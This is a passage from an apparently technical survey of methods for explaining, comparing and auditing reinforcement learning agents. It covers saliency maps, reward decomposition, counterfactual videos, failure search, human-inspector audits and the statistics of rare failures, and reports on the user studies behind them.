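The maps also show little about why the agent preferred one action to another. Huber and colleagues replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, and checked how much the maps changed. The maps depended on what the network had learned, but too little on its final layers, which turn what the network perceives into a Q-value for each action. Maps for going left and going right can therefore look much the same.

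In their user study, 134 participants in four groups saw either HIGHLIGHTS-DIV or random clips, with or without maps. Of the three agents, one had learned from the normal score, one received rewards only for power pellets, and one lost an extra 100 points whenever a ghost caught it. Participants picked up to three objects that mattered most to each agent's strategy, and the researchers marked their choices against an answer key written beforehand. The table shows the average total for the three agents.

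| Clips | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.5 | 0.73 |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV | 2.5 | 2.55 |

The choice of clips made a clear difference, with p-values of 0.008 without maps and 0.00003 with them. The maps did not help. Among people who saw random clips, those with maps scored half as high on average as those without, so the maps may even have hurt them. Huber and colleagues tested only whether maps raised the score. Their p-value for random clips was 0.965, so the same test in the opposite direction would give about 0.035. They had not planned that comparison, so it suggests possible harm but does not establish it.

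Participants also described each strategy in their own words. Among those who saw HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips, descriptions scored 2.13 with maps and 1.50 without, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.088). Most of the gain came from people noticing that the agents mainly used the area around Ms. Pac-Man. The clips themselves were more useful for identifying an agent's goals.

Participants mentioned the maps in fewer than a third of the reasons they gave for their answers. Some people in the pilot studies misread maps that highlighted many areas. They thought the agent was good because it seemed to consider more information, but it had not yet learned which information mattered.

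### Reward decomposition

Instead of highlighting pixels, reward decomposition splits the Q-value into the kinds of reward the agent expects:

$$Q(s,a)=\sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

Each reward component has its own output in the network, and the agent chooses the action with the highest total across components. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues used four components for Ms. Pac-Man: dots, power pellets, edible ghosts and dying. They showed the components as bars beside a still image of the moment.

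At the junction, the estimates might look like this:

| Component | Go left | Go right | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dots | 24 | 17 | +7 |
| Power pellets | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Edible ghosts | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Dying | −6 | −2 | −4 |
| Total | 26 | 23 | +3 |

By these figures, the agent expects a greater loss from dying if it goes left, but the extra dots outweigh it. The difference column explains the choice. Edible ghosts add 5 points to the Q-value of each action, so they are no reason to prefer either. In their Ms. Pac-Man study, Septon and colleagues showed bars for the chosen action only, because several of the nine actions have the same effect. A viewer who sees only the bars for going left cannot tell which of them led the agent to prefer it.

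These bars come from the estimates the agent uses to choose its actions, whereas a saliency map is reconstructed afterwards. But someone has to build the components into the network before training. If the agent is already trained, an inspector with a simulator can force each action many times and add up each kind of reward separately. This gives the actual returns rather than the ones the agent expected, and a large difference between the two would be worth investigating.

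Septon and colleagues ran two online studies, one with 127 people and a simulated highway, the other with 159 people and Ms. Pac-Man. Each participant saw either HIGHLIGHTS moments or randomly sampled ones, with or without bars, and judged which of two rewards an agent prioritized. The bars significantly improved the answers in both studies. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Ms. Pac-Man, and once people had the bars, the choice of moments made no significant difference overall.

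The choice of moments may still matter when an agent's preferences are close. One driving agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. Participants who saw bars and HIGHLIGHTS moments answered 55% of the questions about it correctly, compared with 44% for those who saw bars and random moments. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so this needs a larger study.

The groups with bars saw stills while those without bars watched short videos, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the bars. The task also suited the bars unusually well, as Septon and colleagues acknowledge, because it asked about the quantities they display. The result is good evidence that bars help people learn an agent's priorities, but much weaker evidence that they help people predict the agent's next move or spot a mistake.

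### Showing what another action would have led to

Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, took a more direct approach and let viewers watch the alternative. Their program, COViz, does this for an agent driving a car on a highway:

1. At each step, it saves the state of the simulator and looks up the agent's second-best action.
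2. It forces that action, lets the agent carry on as usual, and records seven steps.
3. It restores the saved state and lets the agent take its preferred action.
4. It plays both futures in one video. The agent's car is green, and a red rectangle starts at the same place and moves away as the alternative unfolds.

For a summary, the program picks the states where the two futures end up furthest apart in value:

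$$I(s_i)=\left|V(s^{\text{chosen}}_{i+k})-V(s^{\text{forced}}_{i+k})\right|$$

where k is the number of steps. Seven was a compromise, because a shorter video may end before the difference appears and a longer one depends more on later decisions.

Amitai and colleagues first tried to select states by the gap between Q-values, but this failed in the highway environment. In those states the agent had a strong reason to return to its original path, so it corrected the forced action at once, and the futures with and without that action looked almost identical. Amitai and colleagues suggest forcing a sequence of actions instead of a single one.

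In their two studies, participants again judged which of two rewards an agent prioritized. Each participant received one kind of explanation in the first study and three kinds in the second, each for a different agent. The table shows the share of correct answers.

| Explanation | First study, 115 people | Second study, 49 people |
|---|---|---|
| Clips only | 0.31 | Not tested |
| Counterfactual outcome | 0.42 | 0.40 |
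| Reward bars | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| Both together | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The combination was significantly better than either explanation alone in both studies. Practice may have helped in the second study, where the combination always came last, but the first study did not have this problem. Both studies have another flaw, because the bars shown alone covered only the chosen action, while the combined display had bars for both actions. Some of the gain may therefore come from comparing the two sets of bars rather than from adding the video. A group shown both sets of bars without the video would have settled this.

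Amitai and colleagues describe the single explanations as better than guessing. This can be true only if the questions had a third answer, such as "no preference", because guessing between two answers would score 0.5.

In the second study, the combination helped participants most, but 53% ranked it last and 57% ranked the counterfactual video first. In the first study, satisfaction was highest for plain clips, which led to the worst answers, although the differences in satisfaction were not significant.

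*SPOTting the Future* (Gozlan and Goldman, 2026) extends the idea from one alternative to a tree of likely futures. At each state, the program draws 100 actions from the agent's policy, simulates each distinct action once, and repeats this to a depth of three decisions. It then compares the most common path with the one that starts from the second most common action. An action with a probability of 1% has a 63% chance of appearing among 100 draws, but one with a probability of 0.1% has only a 10% chance. If the agent is nearly certain of an action, the tree may therefore contain no alternative to it, even when the action is a mistake that an inspector would want to find.

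Gozlan and Goldman demonstrate this with a traffic-light agent at a junction where a stopped car blocks a lane beyond the sensors' range. The agent's observations looked normal, but the tree showed that another light phase would lead to less waiting. However, the simulation that produced the tree contained the stopped car. At a real junction, the simulation would include the blockage only if someone had reported it. Gozlan and Goldman have not yet run user studies.

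### Tracing a decision to recorded behaviour

Another way to explain a decision is to find the past experience that led to it. In *Explaining RL Decisions with Trajectories*, Deshmukh, Dasgupta and colleagues (2023) did this for offline reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories. They turn each trajectory into a list of numbers, group similar trajectories into clusters, and train new agents, each with one cluster left out. If leaving out a cluster changes the decision, they attribute the decision to that cluster. For the junction, this would mean removing all recordings of dashes for nearby dots, retraining, and checking whether the new agent still goes left.

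Removal is stronger evidence of influence than resemblance, because a stored snapshot may look just like the current screen without having influenced the agent. But removal can miss an influence when the same behaviour could be learned from other data. If two clusters each contain enough examples of dashing for dots for the agent to learn the habit, leaving out only one won't change its behaviour.

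Deshmukh and colleagues also asked people which trajectories led to an agent's decisions in a simple grid. On average, people were wrong 30% of the time. This supports having such a tool, but it doesn't show that people do better with one.

Whole trajectories can be too coarse, since a single game may include dashes for dots, escapes and long stretches in empty corridors. *Behaviour Discovery and Attribution for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Rishav, Nath and colleagues, 2025) therefore splits trajectories into shorter segments, each with one kind of behaviour. Clifford and colleagues note that people may also be unable to tell what the trajectories in a cluster have in common. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) extends attribution to agents that gather their own data while they learn.

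In March 2026, Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *TREX*, applied the approach to agents with several objectives. A user tells such an agent how much weight to give to each objective, such as speed and saving energy. For each set of weights, TREX works as follows:

1. The finished agent plays 25 episodes of up to 500 steps, with 5% random actions.
2. The program cuts the recordings into overlapping pieces of 20 steps and groups them into clusters.
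3. It trains a smaller copy of the agent on all the pieces, and further copies that each leave out one cluster.
4. It compares the copies' returns on each objective.

The clearest result came from HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot, with equal weight on speed and energy.

| Recordings used to train the copy | Speed return | Energy return |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,781 | 2,129 |
| Without cluster 0 | 2,387 (+34%) | 1,813 (−15%) |
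| Without cluster 1 | 2,206 (+24%) | 2,004 (−6%) |
| Without cluster 2 | 1,273 (−29%) | 2,360 (+11%) |

Without cluster 0, the copy runs faster and saves less energy. Cluster 0 should therefore contain slow movement that uses little energy, and the clips confirm this by showing the robot taking small, slow hops. One passage in the paper's discussion reverses the effect, but the returns are consistent with the clips.

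Unlike Deshmukh and colleagues, who remove training data, Rajapakse and colleagues remove behaviour that the trained agent produced. Their results show which behaviour a copy needs to strike the same balance, but not which experiences taught the original agent to strike it.

The copies are also imperfect. For Swimmer, a simulated swimming robot, with a weight of 0.25 on speed, the copy trained on all the recordings had a speed return 36% higher than the original agent's. Leaving out a cluster changed the copy's return by at most 28%, so the copying error was larger than any effect the copies were meant to measure. Rajapakse and colleagues report no spread over repeated training runs and ran no user study.

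Their influence scores should not be compared between robots, because the paper doesn't calculate them all the same way. The formula multiplies each of the two percentage changes by the user's weight for it, then takes the difference. The scores for Swimmer and for Ant, a four-legged robot, follow this formula, but those for HalfCheetah leave out the weights. HalfCheetah's cluster 0 has a score of 0.488 in the paper and would have 0.244 with the weights.

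### Summaries written by a language model

Admoni and colleagues replaced clips with text in a method called SySLLM. A hand-written program describes each observation and action in words, such as the position of a key or a step forward, and the language model GPT-4 Turbo writes a summary from these descriptions and the running reward. The researchers generated ten summaries of each agent and kept one that was neither the most typical nor the most unusual. This choice balances general and specific statements, but it doesn't check whether they are true.

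To look for invented claims, Admoni and colleagues recruited six graduate students who work on reinforcement learning. Each student watched about two minutes of video per agent and wrote a summary. The researchers split all the summaries into separate points and compared them, giving half a mark for a partial match. The language model's text covered 81% of the students' points. The students then judged the model's points they had not made themselves, and in total 82% of the model's points passed. All the students who judged one agent rejected the claim that it "frequently checks for walls in its path and adjacent tiles".

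Two minutes of video cannot confirm a claim about 50 episodes, so this test only measures whether a point seems right to an expert. A calculation is a better check for many points. For example, one summary gave the length of a typical episode as 15 to 25 steps, and the average over 500 episodes was 20.25. An inspector can split a summary into single claims, check them by counting where possible, and look for clips that contradict the rest.

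The agents had to unlock doors or avoid obstacles in small grid worlds, where accurate descriptions are easy to generate. If a description of Ms. Pac-Man left out the ghosts' direction of travel, the language model would have to guess it. GPT-4 Turbo is also several generations old. Newer models may invent less, but they too depend on what the descriptions contain.

Most participants in the user study preferred the text to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV videos, but it did not make them significantly better at recognising any of the three agents (p = 0.31, 0.41 and 0.39). Accuracy was higher with the text for some agents and lower for others. For one agent, readers of the text were significantly more confident in their answers but not significantly more accurate.

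Some participants liked the text because it explained why the agent acted as it did. But the language model had no access to the agent's network or Q-values, so any reason it gave was its own interpretation of the recorded behaviour. People may be less likely to notice that a reason is an interpretation when they read it in a fluent sentence than when they infer it from a clip themselves.

### Summaries for teams of agents

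When several agents work together, a clip of each one may not show how they coordinate. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies*, published by Boggess, Kraus and Feng in November 2025, deals with teams in which each agent sees only its own surroundings. It summarises an episode as a diagram of tasks. The method lists each agent's tasks in order, draws an arrow from each task to the next, merges tasks that several agents did together, and removes arrows that the others already imply. If robot 1 does task A and then C, and robot 2 does B and then helps with C, the diagram has arrows from A to C and from B to C, but none between A and B, because the records do not show which came first.

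The program also answers questions such as "When do robots 2 and 4 do task C?" It finds the shortest logical rule that separates the moments when they did the task from the others. In the answer, "must" marks a condition that always came before the task, and "may" marks one whose order is unknown. This distinction is useful because it shows what is uncertain, but the answers are sometimes uninformative. In the largest warehouse test, they contained no certain conditions and 153 uncertain ones.

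In the study of the summaries, twenty people each used both the new diagrams and a comparison method with a separate flowchart for each agent. The diagrams showed the three most frequent plans from 100 episodes and how often each occurred. Participants correctly answered an average of 4.25 out of 6 questions with the diagrams and 3.1 with the flowcharts, a significant difference. They rated the two methods similarly on seven qualities. The diagrams were rated significantly higher only for completeness (p ≤ 0.04), and with seven tests, one such result could easily arise by chance.

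The study of the answers to questions had 21 participants and used a rescue task with four agents. Participants predicted the team's behaviour more accurately than with the comparison method for all three types of question, and in this study they also gave higher ratings for all seven qualities. The gains were large, but the study used only two questions of each type per method, and the comparison method simply merged separate explanations of the individual agents.

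Showing the most frequent plans works only if plans repeat. In a rescue scenario with nine agents and seven tasks, 100 episodes produced 100 different diagrams, so the top three plans would cover 3% of the episodes. Boggess and colleagues found that the number of arrows per diagram took only six values, but two diagrams with the same number of arrows can still describe quite different plans. An inspector should state what share of episodes the displayed plans cover.

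### The junction explained in each form

The table applies each form to the Ms. Pac-Man junction, with invented results. The third column lists statements the evidence supports, and the last lists conclusions a viewer might draw but would still have to test. Since there is only one agent, the task-order row treats clearing a corridor and eating a power pellet as tasks.

| Form | What the viewer sees | Supported by the evidence | The viewer's inference |
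|---|---|---|---|
| Clip | She goes left, eats four dots and escapes | The agent went left here and survived | It judged the danger correctly |
| Saliency map | The dots are bright and the ghost is dark | The dots contributed to the Q-value of going left | It overlooked the ghost |
| Reward bars | Left is 7 better for dots and 4 worse for dying | In the agent's estimates, the dots outweigh the added risk | Those estimates are accurate |
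| Counterfactual outcome | After a forced turn right, she has 40 points fewer seven steps later | Going right cost 40 points over seven steps in this simulation | Going left was better for the whole game |
| Trajectory attribution | A copy trained without dashes for dots goes right | The copy needs those recordings to go left | The original agent learned the habit from such moments |
| Text summary | "The agent takes calculated risks to collect dots" | It went towards dots near a ghost in 31 of 40 recorded cases | It calculates the risk |
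| Task order | In 62 of 100 games, she cleared this corridor before eating the nearest power pellet | This order is more common than the reverse | The agent saves the pellet for later |

An inspector can test several of these inferences with the saved state. One test of whether the agent overlooked the ghost is to remove the ghost and recompute the Q-values. If the difference between left and right stays at about 3, the ghost had little effect on the choice. If the difference rises to 7, the network took the ghost into account, but the dots outweighed it. To test the agent's estimate of the danger, the inspector can replay the moment a few hundred times, force the agent to go left each time, and compare the average loss from dying with the 6 points the agent expected.

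## Using selected moments to approve, reject or supervise an agent

Huang and colleagues propose a procedure in which an inspector judges an agent using their own knowledge of the task, since a clip of the agent's behaviour does not include a standard for judging it. The inspector compares the states that a competent person would consider critical with those the agent treats as critical. The differences show where the agent needs more training or a supervisor.

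### The audit in order

The steps below follow their procedure, with a written list and a direct test added.

1. Before watching any clips, the inspector lists the situations in which a wrong action would be costly.
2. The inspector views the agent's own critical states and the action it takes in each.
3. The inspector goes through both lists and marks wrong actions, missing states and states that the agent wrongly treats as critical.
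4. For every missing state, the inspector puts the agent in that situation and records what it does.
5. The inspector approves the agent, rejects it, or approves it on condition that a person takes over in certain situations.

Huang and colleagues use the example of a self-driving car to illustrate the comparison. The car treats red lights, pedestrians on a crosswalk and empty crosswalks as critical. The table adds a case in which the action is wrong.

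| Situation | Critical to the inspector | Critical to the agent | Agent's action | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red light | Yes | Yes | Stops | No objection |
| Pedestrian on a crosswalk | Yes | Yes | Stops | No objection |
| Pedestrian crossing elsewhere | Yes | No | Not in the summary | Test it, and have a person drive there until it passes |
| Empty crosswalk | No | Yes | Stops | Find out what the agent is reacting to |
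| Car ahead brakes hard | Yes | Yes | Swerves into an occupied lane | Reject |

A state can be missing from the summary because there was no room for it. Huang and colleagues showed ten images to represent 1,000 critical states in their driving experiment. The direct test in step 4 shows whether the agent really fails to treat a situation as critical, and whether it acts correctly anyway.

Wrongly treating a state as critical is the least harmful of the three errors, since a car that stops at an empty crosswalk mostly wastes time. But the stop may mean the agent is reacting to the painted stripes rather than to people. Huang and colleagues leave open whether to trust an agent that scores well but whose critical states make no sense. They suspect such an agent would fail in situations it wasn't trained on. This argument doesn't apply to agents that look certain in every state.

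If the agent is deployed with a supervisor, that person can also use the audit to decide when to step in. The supervisor can leave the agent alone when the choice of action hardly matters, or when the situation is critical and the inspector has approved what the agent does there. The supervisor should take over when the situation is critical to people but not to the agent. Without the audit, a supervisor could not distinguish these situations from the critical ones in which the inspector has approved the agent's behaviour.

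Judging an agent by selected moments assumes that it will act in a new situation as it did in a similar one, which may not hold. A self-driving car that stops for a pedestrian in daylight may not stop at night, so the approval should list the conditions that the inspector tested. The supervisor also needs time to react. Taking the wheel when a pedestrian steps into the road may be too late, so it is safer for the supervisor to take control before the car enters a street where people cross at any point.

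### Do people notice the errors?

Huang and colleagues first tested this with Pong, using critical states they put together by hand. The 72 participants first judged which of six game situations were critical. One group was then told only that the agent wins 95% of its games. The others saw a set of critical states that had no errors, showed a wrong action, left out a state or included an unnecessary one. Finally, participants said whether they would take control in each of the six situations.

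People who saw a wrong action rated the agent significantly worse than people who saw the error-free set on trust, willingness to deploy it and whether it needed help (p < 0.0001 for each). Missing and needless states did not significantly change these ratings. People who saw such errors took control somewhat more often, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.11). With about 12 people per group, the study may have been too small to detect a moderate effect.

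Participants largely failed to react to the missing state, even though they had already judged the situations themselves. Thinking about the critical states beforehand is therefore not enough, and an inspector should check each one against a list. Participants also intervened too much. Almost half of those who saw the error-free set took control in a critical situation, although they had seen the agent handle a similar one correctly.

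The second study used two trained driving agents and 60 participants. One agent had trained for 10,000 iterations and crashed about once in 700 steps. The other had trained for 3,000 iterations and crashed about once in 640 steps. Their crash rates were close, but the less trained agent failed in some simple traffic situations that the other handled. Each participant saw both agents through critical states, random states or a one-minute recording.

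People who saw the critical states were significantly more inclined to take control from the worse agent than from the better one (p = 0.001), but the difference was not significant in the other two groups. Those who saw critical states also reported more trust in the better agent, though not significantly more. Asking people how much they trust an agent may therefore be a less sensitive measure than asking when they would intervene. Both measures are self-reported, since nobody in the study actually drove.

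Showing people critical states can help them tell agents apart but still leave them too trusting of a bad one. In this study, people who saw critical states were less inclined to take control of either agent than people in the other groups. Some of their extra trust in the worse agent was misplaced, because it could not handle two of the seven critical test situations.

### Choosing the better of two agents

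In Amir and Amir's experiments, participants watched clips of two Pac-Man agents and chose which should play on their behalf, earning 10 cents for each correct choice. Each pair came from a set of three agents, which had trained for 200, 400 and 2,000 games and averaged 2,262, 2,732 and 3,826 points, respectively. The clips did not show the score. In the first experiment, 40 people saw HIGHLIGHTS clips, random clips and clips from the start of play. In the second, 48 people saw HIGHLIGHTS, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV and random clips.

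Each result is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a correct choice with one kind of summary to the odds with another. The last column shows what each ratio would mean if half the choices made with the weaker summary were correct.

| Comparison | Participants | Odds ratio | 50% correct would become |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIGHLIGHTS against opening clips | 40 | 12.09 | 92% |
| HIGHLIGHTS against random clips | 40 | 2.38 | 70% |
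| HIGHLIGHTS against random clips, second experiment | 48 | 3.06 | 75% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against random clips | 48 | 5.15 | 84% |
| HIGHLIGHTS-DIV against HIGHLIGHTS, hardest pair only | 48 | 4.2 | 81% |

The first ratio is large mostly because the opening clips were so bad. They misled people most about the pair that should have been easiest, probably because the best agent took risks early in the game. Random clips are the fairer comparison. HIGHLIGHTS beat them significantly only for the pair trained for 400 and 2,000 games in the first experiment, but for all three pairs in the second. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV improved on HIGHLIGHTS only for the two weakest agents, which were the hardest to tell apart.

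People's confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. In the second experiment, they chose much more accurately with HIGHLIGHTS than with random clips but were no more confident. Amir and Amir suggest that viewers of a short summary don't know what it leaves out. So feeling that they have seen enough is not a good reason for an inspector to stop.

Single events also swayed people. When they compared the two weakest agents using HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, many mentioned that one summary showed Pac-Man being caught. Their choice happened to be correct, but good agents also get caught sometimes, so a clip like this could have led them to the wrong choice. Amir and Amir recommend telling viewers how likely each situation is. Comparing agents was also easier than deciding whether to approve one, because a person can correctly pick the better of two agents when neither is fit for use.

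### Showing where two agents would act differently

Because separate summaries of two good agents may look alike, *I Don't Think So* introduces an algorithm called DISAGREEMENTS, which puts both agents in the same situations:

1. One agent, the leader, plays. At every step, the program also asks the other agent what it would do.
2. When the answers differ, the program saves the state and lets the other agent play on alone for a few steps. It then restores the state, and the leader continues.
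3. After ten games, the agents swap roles, because the leader determines which situations come up.
4. The program ranks the disagreements by how far apart in value the two agents end up, and shows the top five with both agents on screen at once.

The end point matters because a disagreement may have no consequences, for example, when one car overtakes on the left and the other on the right.

The first experiment had 74 participants and three Frogger agents, with average scores of about 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000. For all three pairs of agents, people who saw DISAGREEMENTS summaries identified the better agent significantly more often than people who saw HIGHLIGHTS summaries (p < 0.0001 for the two pairs with the best agent, p = 0.018 for the third). Part of the difference again came from a single clip in the HIGHLIGHTS summary of the best agent, in which the frog jumped back and forth between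 logs. Viewers described this agent as indecisive, although it scored about twice as much as the others.

The experiment varied both the choice of moments and the way it showed them, so it cannot separate their effects. DISAGREEMENTS viewers saw both agents side by side in one scene, while HIGHLIGHTS viewers watched two separate videos. Showing a third group HIGHLIGHTS moments with both agents on screen would have helped distinguish the two effects.

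In the second experiment, 45 people judged which of two highway agents had more of a trait, such as keeping its distance from other cars. They did significantly better with DISAGREEMENTS than with HIGHLIGHTS for one pair of agents (p = 0.014), mostly because the HIGHLIGHTS summary of one agent happened to show it only in the bottom lane. On one question about the other pair, they did better with HIGHLIGHTS, though not significantly. DISAGREEMENTS is therefore well supported for finding the more skilful agent, but not for describing how agents' traits differ.

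Agents with continuous actions almost never choose exactly the same action, so for these agents Du and colleagues' search for diverging scenes takes the place of DISAGREEMENTS. They tested the search on robots that had to cross a space with ten moving people, using three versions of one agent from different stages of training. Participants picked the better of two robots in 114 of 120 cases (95%) with clips from the search, and in 65 of 120 (54%) with clips of randomly generated scenes. Participants ranked all three robots correctly in 26 of 40 cases with the search and 12 of 40 without it. Guessing would give the correct ranking about one time in six.

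Randomly generated scenes were least useful for comparing the better agents. With these scenes, 80% of participants found it easy to tell their worst-ranked robot from the middle one, but only 35% found it easy to tell the middle one from the best. With the search, about 80% found that second comparison easy. As agents improve, they behave alike in more ordinary situations, so searching for differences helps an inspector more.

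These methods suit approving an update. If an inspector has already approved one version of an agent, its disagreements with the new version show what has changed, but not how often the two disagree or what faults they share.

### Searching for failures

Summaries of recorded play contain only situations that the agent happened to meet. Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal (2019), in *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, generate new ones. They train a network on 10,000 frames of an agent's play to compress each image to 100 numbers and rebuild it. A search program then adjusts the numbers to find an image that meets a chosen target:

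$$\min_x\; T\big(g(x)\big)+\alpha R(x)$$

Here x is the list of numbers, g(x) is the image built from it, and T is a score that is low when the agent's output matches the target. The term R keeps x close to values that produce realistic images, and α sets the weight of R. The target might be a state in which even the best action has a low Q-value, or one in which a particular action has a high Q-value.

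In the game Seaquest, a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. For each action, Rupprecht and colleagues searched for images in which that action had a high Q-value. Many of the images showed an almost empty oxygen gauge, whatever the action. Only going up makes sense when oxygen is that low, so they suspected that the agent had not learned to surface. When they ran the agent, suffocation was its main cause of death.

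Generated images can contain errors that affect how an agent plays. Rupprecht and colleagues tested this by letting agents play while seeing only rebuilt images. The Pong agent still scored 14, as it did with real images, but the Q\*bert agent's score fell from 64 to 31. A suspicious image is therefore a reason to set up the same situation in the real game, but it doesn't prove that the agent has a fault.

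#### Testing where decisions matter most

An inspector who has a model of the environment, with the probability of every outcome, can do more than look for examples. Pranger, Chockler and colleagues (2024), in *Test Where Decisions Matter*, use such a model to decide which states to test and to prove that others are safe:

1. For every state, the program calculates the probability of staying safe if the agent acts as well as possible from there, and if it acts as badly as possible.
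2. If even the worst behaviour meets the safety requirement, the state is safe. If even the best behaviour does not, the state is unsafe.
3. The program ranks the states by how much the choice of action matters for safety.
4. It asks the agent for its action in the highest-ranked states and removes the other actions there from the model.
5. It repeats the calculation until the best and worst cases nearly agree.

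The ranking has the same form as the gap between Q-values:

$$\text{rank}(s)=\max_a e(s,a)-\min_a e(s,a)$$

e(s, a) is the highest probability of staying safe that any policy could achieve after action a. It comes from the model, not the agent, so a danger the agent has not learned about still ranks high.

Suppose a corridor leads from cell A to cell B, and at B the agent can turn back or step into lava. At first, A has rank 0, because an agent that enters B can still turn back. B has rank 1, so the program tests B first. If the agent steps into the lava there, entering B becomes fatal, so A's rank rises to 1 and the program tests A next. The search therefore works backwards from each mistake to the decisions that lead to it.

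Pranger and colleagues tried this on a 196-state grid with lava and slippery tiles. The program needed to query only 33 of the agent's actions to classify every state, with 145 safe and 51 unsafe. When it picked states at random, it had to query almost all of them. In a drone task with 25,517 states, the program tested controllers designed to be safe. At the two highest noise levels, it found 15 and 775 states in which the controllers behaved unsafely although a safe choice existed.

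For the Atari game Skiing, with about 2.2 million states, the program grouped similar critical states and tested only a fifth of each group. This cut the number of tests by up to a factor of five but removed the guarantee, because the agent can still make mistakes in the untested states. The proofs in the smaller tasks also hold only if the model is accurate, and few inspectors have an accurate model for a car in city traffic.

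#### Choosing difficult starting situations

An inspector who has only a simulator can still choose how each episode begins. Many testing methods look for starting situations that lead to low rewards. Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026), in *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, point out that rewards give little guidance when an agent almost always succeeds. In the pole-balancing task Cart Pole, for example, every successful episode has the same reward. They instead use human knowledge of the task, such as the fact that a spacecraft is harder to land if it starts at a higher speed.

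Their method tests the hardest settings first and then fills the largest gaps between earlier tests. If the inspector has tried values of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1, the next tests are at 1 and 0.5. Filling the gaps is necessary because an agent can succeed at a hard task and fail at an easier one. The method needed less than half as much testing as random testing to find a first failure.

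*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of simulator runs by training a network on the agent's training records to predict how episodes unfold. Given a new starting situation, the network generates several possible episodes and estimates the risk of failure. Only the most promising cases go to the real simulator. With the same number of simulator runs, the method found on average 29% more new failures than the best earlier combination in a parking task, 22% more with a simulated humanoid and 79% more in a driving task.

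Xu and colleagues also found that records from training don't always match how the finished agent behaves. When they reran 4,547 recorded parking situations with the finished agent, it succeeded in 71 where it had failed during training and failed in 20 where it had succeeded. An inspector should therefore rerun old failures before counting them against an agent, and rerun a sample of old successes too. The same applies to the snapshots that DRL-Monitor stores during training.

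A failure can also help repair the agent. *VESPA* (2026) uses a verification program that either proves a policy safe or returns regions from which a violation is inevitable under that policy. Further training then starts some episodes in those regions, which the agent might otherwise never visit. This training may also change the agent's behaviour elsewhere, so the inspector has to repeat the audit.

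### Dangers the agent does not recognise

Rupprecht and colleagues found a blind spot in a driving agent trained among careful pedestrians, who crossed only at traffic lights or when no car was coming. They generated images of situations in which the agent expected a low return. The images showed other cars, traffic lights and junctions, but none showed the car about to hit a person. They then tested the agent among pedestrians who looked at their phones while crossing, and it ran people over.

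Only the second test proved the fault. Careful pedestrians rarely end up in front of a car, so the network that generated the images had probably been trained on few such scenes and might have been unable to produce one. The missing images could therefore have come from gaps in the generator's training as well as the agent's.

The best protection is for the inspector to list dangerous situations, set up each one and watch what the agent does. For dangers that nobody thought of, the inspector needs a score that does not depend on the agent's estimates of reward. This score can come from a model of the environment, as in the work of Pranger and colleagues, or from the Q-values of a better-trained agent. *xSRL* (2024) uses a separate estimate of risk and marks a state as safety-critical if the agent's chosen action there exceeds a set risk limit, however much reward the agent expects. A risk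 estimate learned from data without accidents would have the same blind spot.

Random samples are easy to add because choosing them doesn't require judging which moments are important. If 5% of an agent's play involves a situation that the ranking ignores, 20 random clips have a 64% chance of including at least one example. This assumes the clips are drawn independently from many episodes, since clips from the same game tend to be similar.

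During operation, a supervisor can use disagreement between the two scores as an alarm. If the independent score is high and the agent's own score is low, the agent may be treating a dangerous moment as routine. An alarm for every critical state would be much less useful, because with Huang and colleagues' cut-off of the top 10% it would sound on one step in ten.

### Failures too rare to appear

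If an agent fails in a share p of its episodes, and the episodes are independent, the probability of seeing at least one failure in n episodes is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

Amir and Amir's summaries drew on 50 simulated games. An agent that fails in 1 of 100 games has only a 39% chance of failing at least once in 50. Raising that chance to 95% takes 299 games.

| Failure rate | Chance of a failure in 50 episodes | Episodes needed for a 95% chance |
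|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 99.5% | 29 |
| 1.4 in 100 | 51% | 213 |
| 1 in 100 | 39% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.9% | 2,995 |

Xu and colleagues' parking agent failed 1.4% of the time when they reran the recorded situations. An inspector who watched 50 of its attempts would have about an even chance of seeing no failure.

By the same formula, an agent that gets through 50 episodes without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as 5.8%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 299 episodes without a failure, the limit is 1%. The inspector should decide on an acceptable failure rate first and calculate the number of episodes from it.

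These figures apply only if somebody notices the failure. A summary with five clips can easily leave it out unless a program adds every recorded failure automatically.

Average scores can hide rare failures too. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) gives an example from tests with deliberately disturbed inputs, in which an agent with catastrophic failures had the highest mean and median returns, ahead of an agent with no such failures. Where rare failures are unacceptable, the paper recommends judging agents by their results under the strongest attacks.

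Searching for failures finds them sooner but does not show how often they happen. If a search finds 40 crashes in 100 tests, the crash rate in normal use could still be one in a million. The inspector needs random episodes to estimate the rate and a search to find what kinds of failure are possible.

### Failures that get too much attention

A reviewer may give too much weight to the failures in a summary. The clips of the caught Pac-Man and the indecisive frog had this effect on people. Abu Hara, Murarri and Zito (2026), in *Reflective Prompted Policy Optimization*, found a similar effect in language models and call it salience bias.

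In their system, one call to a language model proposes settings for a small controller, and the program runs the controller 20 times. Another call, the critic, receives a report on the runs and revises the settings. In one version, the critic received the best, worst and median runs. Of its 1,000 revisions for Cart Pole, 304 made the controller worse. In 233 of these (76.6%), the worst run was worse than the median run and the critic had referred to it in its reasoning.

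Supervision based on a selected run can go wrong, as it did in a simple version of Pong. The controller averaged 2.95 points out of a possible 3, and its worst run scored 2. The critic concluded from that run that the controller moved too little and changed six settings, after which the average fell to 0.15.

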